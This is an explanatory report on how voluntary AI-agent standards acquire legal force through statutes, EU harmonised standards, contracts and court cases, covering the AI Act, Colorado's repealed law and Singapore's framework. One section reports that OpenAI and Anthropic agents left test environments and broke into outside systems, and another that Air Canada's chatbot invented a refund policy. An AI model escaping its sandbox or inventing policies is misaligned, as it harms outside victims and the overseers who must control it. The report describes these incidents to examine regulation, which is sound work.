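Ignoring the October incident practices breaks no law, because the agencies published them as advice. But a voluntary document can gain legal force later if a legislature cites it in a statute, a customer writes it into a contract, or a judge asks why a company didn't follow it.

So far this has happened mostly to general documents such as NIST's AI framework, and much less to newer ones about agents. Most AI-specific laws impose few duties on a company that runs an agent like the shop's refunds agent, but the company is still fully subject to contracts and ordinary liability law.

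### Seven ways to gain force

| Route | What changes for a company | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a statute | The law requires it to follow the document | Nevada requires businesses that take payment cards to follow the card industry's security standard |
| Presumption of compliance | Authorities start by assuming that it meets the law | EN 18286, a European quality-management standard for AI |
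| Legal defence | It can defeat a claim partly by showing that it followed the document | Texas's AI law and NIST's Generative AI Profile |
| Procurement terms | It can't sell to the government otherwise | US agencies' cloud suppliers and SP 800-53 |
| Supervisors' expectations | Examiners may ask why it does something else | US bank regulators and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court may compare its conduct with the document | Long established for older industries; no prominent case on an agent standard |
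| Contracts between firms | It can lose the customer or owe damages | ISO/IEC 42001 in corporate purchasing |

The major card companies control the standard that Nevada cites. Shops usually have to follow it anyway, under their contracts with banks. But Nevada requires the current version, so the card companies can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature. The standard covers any software that handles card numbers, so it would cover the refunds agent if the agent had access to them.

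The Texas law took effect in January 2026. It gives a company a defence if the company substantially follows NIST's profile or another recognised framework and discovered its violation through its own internal review. Following a framework isn't enough if somebody else found the violation.

NIST's catalogue reaches companies outside government largely through procurement. Cloud suppliers that want federal customers usually go through FedRAMP, a programme whose established route checks them against controls from SP 800-53. If NIST finishes its agent overlay, federal agencies could require anyone who sells them AI agents to follow it. Dhiman reports that agencies increasingly treat NIST's AI framework as an expected baseline too.

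Bank supervisors can have a similar effect without making a rule. In August 2025, US bank regulators retired their own cybersecurity questionnaire and pointed banks to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and an industry-written profile, among other options. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to influence supervisors in the same way. If it does, a bank that doesn't follow that work may have to explain its own method to an examiner.

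In court, a company that followed a standard has evidence that it was careful, though a judge can still find the whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs had one. By the same reasoning, a shop that lost customers' money because it hadn't set a simple daily cap couldn't defend itself by showing that no standard required one.

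A court can also find a company at fault without relying on a standard. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. A standard can even hurt a company that adopts it carelessly. If the company's written policy promises quarterly attack tests that it never runs, a claimant's lawyer can use the policy against it.

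Contracts are the quickest way to make a voluntary standard legally binding, because two companies can sign one within days. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as having gone from a voluntary standard to a requirement for vendors in corporate buying reviews. Bright Defense sells compliance services and so benefits from this trend, but vendors' eagerness to announce their certificates is consistent with its account. However, a promise to "address the OWASP risks" gives a customer little to enforce unless the contract also specifies an agent and a required test result.

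### What a harmonised standard does in the European Union

The EU's AI Act states many requirements in general terms. Article 14, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, but doesn't specify how many approvals one person can sensibly review in an hour. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. The process has four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard.
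2. Their committees draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applications, which is a high-risk use. If the company follows a cited standard on oversight, it can show the authorities that it did, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why. If there is no such standard, or the company chooses to comply in another way, it has to persuade the authorities that its approval screen is good enough. Even when a system complies, the Act lets authorities act against it if it turns out to be dangerous. The Commission therefore slightly overstated the effect of cited standards when it told the European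 Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that manufacturers relying on them are "automatically deemed compliant".

The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026. The standards organisations issued a draft, prEN 18286, for comment on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. They adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

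Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality-management system. EN 18286 sets requirements for that system, including rules on governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. It is one part of a set of standards that will also deal with risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CEN and CENELEC are two of the organisations that write these standards, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." Following EN 18286 helps a company comply with Article 17, but the company still has to show separately that its hiring agent resists attacks and that people can oversee it.

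The presumption of conformity may not cover Article 17. The European Commission's request for the standards describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. Article 17 is in the next part of the Act, which sets out duties for companies. An amendment from July 2026 refers to a presumption for both parts, so lawmakers probably meant to include Article 17. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 should check the wording of the Commission's decision.

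ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act because the Commission hasn't cited it. It would also be a poor fit. It applies to an organisation and lets the company set its own objectives, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A certified company can reuse its records and internal audits for EN 18286, but it has to add anything the Act requires that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open.

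The specifications for policy checks and agent identity don't have this legal status either. The log required by the Agent Control Standard could help a provider show that its agent keeps adequate records, but an authority could reject that evidence without having to rebut a presumption of conformity. OWASP and Microsoft cannot change this alone, because the European organisations would have to include the content in a standard of their own and the Commission would have to cite it.

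### Which dates apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the date when the high-risk rules begin. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old date of 2 August 2026, which many guides still give.

| Systems | Old date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
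| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act still took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption suits machines that are rarely redesigned, but an agent's supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. If authorities treat each new model as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. If they don't, a hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could become a very different product through small updates and never have to meet the rules. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by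 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### How the AI Act treats agents

The Act's main provisions apply to any "AI system" and don't mention agents. The term covers software that works with some autonomy and affects its surroundings, as most agents do. A company's obligations then depend on the agent's purpose.

The refunds agent is probably not high-risk, so the main duty is to tell customers they are writing to an AI system. This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. A shop that built its own agent may therefore be a provider without realising it.

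Much heavier duties will apply to hiring agents from December 2027. The provider will need a risk-management system, logs, human oversight and protection against attacks. The company that uses the agent, called the deployer, will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months.

General-purpose agents are harder to fit into this scheme. A company might buy an office agent to manage email and calendars, and a manager might then ask it to rank job applicants. The provider didn't sell it for that, so nobody prepared it to meet the high-risk rules. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It is unclear whether one manager's request would count as such a change, but a company could avoid the question with a runtime rule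 that blocks the agent from opening applicants' files.

Since July, the Act has mentioned agents once, in an annex that the Digital Omnibus added. The annex lists codes for the kinds of AI an outside assessment body is competent to examine, and the last code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This is somewhat confusing because another code already covers generative AI systems, and most agents are built on generative models. The practical effect is small because, among the uses listed in Annex III, the codes currently cover only biometric systems, such as face recognition. A body that assesses hiring agents therefore wouldn't need a code.

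The Digital Omnibus also settles who supervises agents. The AI Office is responsible when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system built on it. National authorities supervise most other agents. There are exceptions, including for some systems from banks and the police. If OpenAI sells an agent based on its own model, it generally answers to the AI Office, while a shop that builds a refunds agent on the same model answers to its national authority. If the shop's agent causes harm, the national authority may have the shop's logs while the AI Office deals with the model's developer.

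### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used its new powers in October, when it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents left test environments and broke into outside systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. The office sent them after it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

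The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one could open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. A company that has broken the Act's rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

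The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, but it is harder to justify once an agent has entered another company's computers, because the victim suffers the same harm whether the agent was a product or was being tested. Laws on computer crime and civil liability may apply even if the Act does not.

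Both companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but according to the EU's July regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance. Providers can still use a code that the Commission has judged adequate to show how they meet their duties.

If the research exemption covers these incidents, voluntary documents such as the October practices will remain the most specific rules for tests of this kind. If it doesn't, the Commission could cite those practices as examples of what a careful developer would have done. Either way, the inquiries don't directly concern companies that only use agents.

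### What became of Colorado's defence

Colorado's first AI act, signed in May 2024, gave voluntary AI standards an unusually large role in American law. It required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. Companies could show that care with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's AI framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

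Dhiman notes that the act also recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the violation happened. To use it, a company had to discover and correct the violation itself, for example through attack tests or users' feedback, and also follow one of the recognised frameworks. A lender with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose agent unfairly rejected older applicants could have used the defence if it had found the problem in its own tests and fixed it, but not if it had first learned of the problem from the attorney general.

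No company ever got to use it. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court, and a federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026 (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026). On 14 May, about six weeks before the act was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government that the first act was too prescriptive.

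The new law drops the affirmative defences, along with the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the duty to maintain a risk-management programme. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* seems right that losing the defences matters less than it appears, because much of what they protected companies against has gone too. But older laws against discrimination still apply, and a company accused under them can't rely on Colorado's former defence. GLACIS (2026), a vendor in this market, still recommends following NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 but acknowledges that doing so is "simply no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado."

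Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers. That probably includes an agent that recommends which loan applications to reject, but probably not one that issues refunds for lamps. Companies must disclose their use of the technology and keep records. Developers must document a system's intended uses, known risks and instructions for human oversight, so that the companies that buy it can meet their own duties. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

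A company that adopted NIST's framework only for the Colorado defence lost its reason for using it within weeks. Listing and testing agents under the framework can still be useful, though, because a customer or a court elsewhere may ask for the results.

### State laws that stop at the model developer

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are stricter than Colorado's new law, but they apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law doesn't cover a retailer with $2 billion in sales that runs agents on a purchased model, because the retailer hasn't trained a model above the computing threshold.

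SB 53 also covers different kinds of harm. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law wouldn't require a model developer to report that its own customer service agent had paid a few thousand dollars in false refunds.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a trade publication. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier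 developers, starting in 2028.

SB 53 also gives voluntary standards a modest legal role. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its safety framework. It can choose which ones to use, but it must explain the choice publicly. The state can penalise it for failing to follow its published framework.

A company that deploys agents can use these disclosures when choosing a supplier. However, like a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, they don't cover how the company sets up its own agent.

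### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is closer to what such a company needs. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026 after consulting companies and other government agencies.

The framework has four parts. A company should assess the risks first and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy accordingly. It should make particular people accountable and decide which actions need their approval. It should use technical controls and tests throughout the agent's life. Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and train employees who work with it.

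For the refunds agent, this would mean the $200 limit, a named manager, a policy check with regular attack tests, and a notice to customers. None of these measures is new, and industry documents describe several of them in more detail. But the framework brings them together under a government's name, in a form a manager can use without choosing between the two specifications called ACS.

The authority also asked companies to send comments and case studies for later versions. This lets officials learn from practice without waiting for a formal standard, but companies are more likely to submit case studies of agents that worked than of agents that failed. The framework could gain force in the same ways as NIST's documents, most easily if government agencies or banks in Singapore put it in their contracts.

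### Whether industry should write the details

The best argument for relying on standards is that laws can't contain enough technical detail. A parliament can require that an agent's actions be traceable, but it is poorly suited to settling the format of a delegation token. CEN-CENELEC similarly argues that harmonised standards turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". Standards can also change faster than laws. The Digital Omnibus took almost eight months to go from the Commission's proposal to adoption, and AIUC would have revised its agent standard two or three times in that period.

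However, some details involve more than engineering. Suppose a hiring agent wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in twenty. Engineers can agree on how to measure this rate, but whether it is acceptable depends on how society weighs the applicants' interests against the employer's savings. If the law lets a standards committee set the acceptable rate, the committee decides how to weigh those interests, and it will include few rejected applicants.

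The European process gives outsiders some access. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But national standards bodies hold the votes, so ANEC, like Consumer Reports at the Agentic AI Foundation, can argue but not decide. Participation also takes months of expert time, which a large software company can spare more easily than a trade union.

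Readers may have to pay to see the rules, because standards bodies usually sell their texts, while OWASP and Microsoft publish theirs for free. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards on toy safety form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286, now that the Commission has cited it.

Companies see voluntary standards as a chance to influence later rules. Pillsbury advised financial institutions to respond to NIST's requests for comment because those that engage early "may help shape practical standards before they influence procurement requirements". This is ordinary legal advice, and a consumer group could follow it too. Still, it is evidence that businesses expect voluntary standards to become obligations and want a say beforehand, and it is more direct evidence than the Agent Control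 Standard's announcement.

The critics' most serious complaint is delay, and the AI Act is evidence for it. The July regulation cites late standards as one reason for postponing the rules on hiring and credit systems by sixteen months. It does not suggest that companies stalled on purpose. Many national delegations have to reach consensus, which is slow, and governments were also late in setting up the enforcement authorities. But a company that dislikes a rule has little reason to hurry the committee that must finish its work before the rule can take effect in practice.

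When standards aren't ready, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but those were late as well. The Commission needs technical staff to write them, and if it had enough, it would depend less on industry.

Colorado's experience doesn't fit the theory that voluntary standards keep binding law away. The state's first act gave companies credit for following frameworks they already knew, but it still drew a lawsuit and enough opposition to get it repealed. LexBlog describes federal pressure and the court order as important reasons the final change came so quickly. Companies may still object to a legal duty even when they can choose a familiar way to meet it.

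On balance, governments should use industry's standards for methods but decide for themselves what harm is acceptable. They should also cite a particular version of a standard, as the EU does with EN 18286:2026. Updates then take longer than under Nevada's approach, but officials must review each change before it becomes part of the law.

Lawmakers could address the delay separately by writing a few simple duties that begin on a fixed date, even if the detailed standard is late. For high-risk agents, these could include a named person in charge, a record of every action, and a tested way to stop the agent. Companies already know how to do all of this, so they wouldn't need to wait for the standard.
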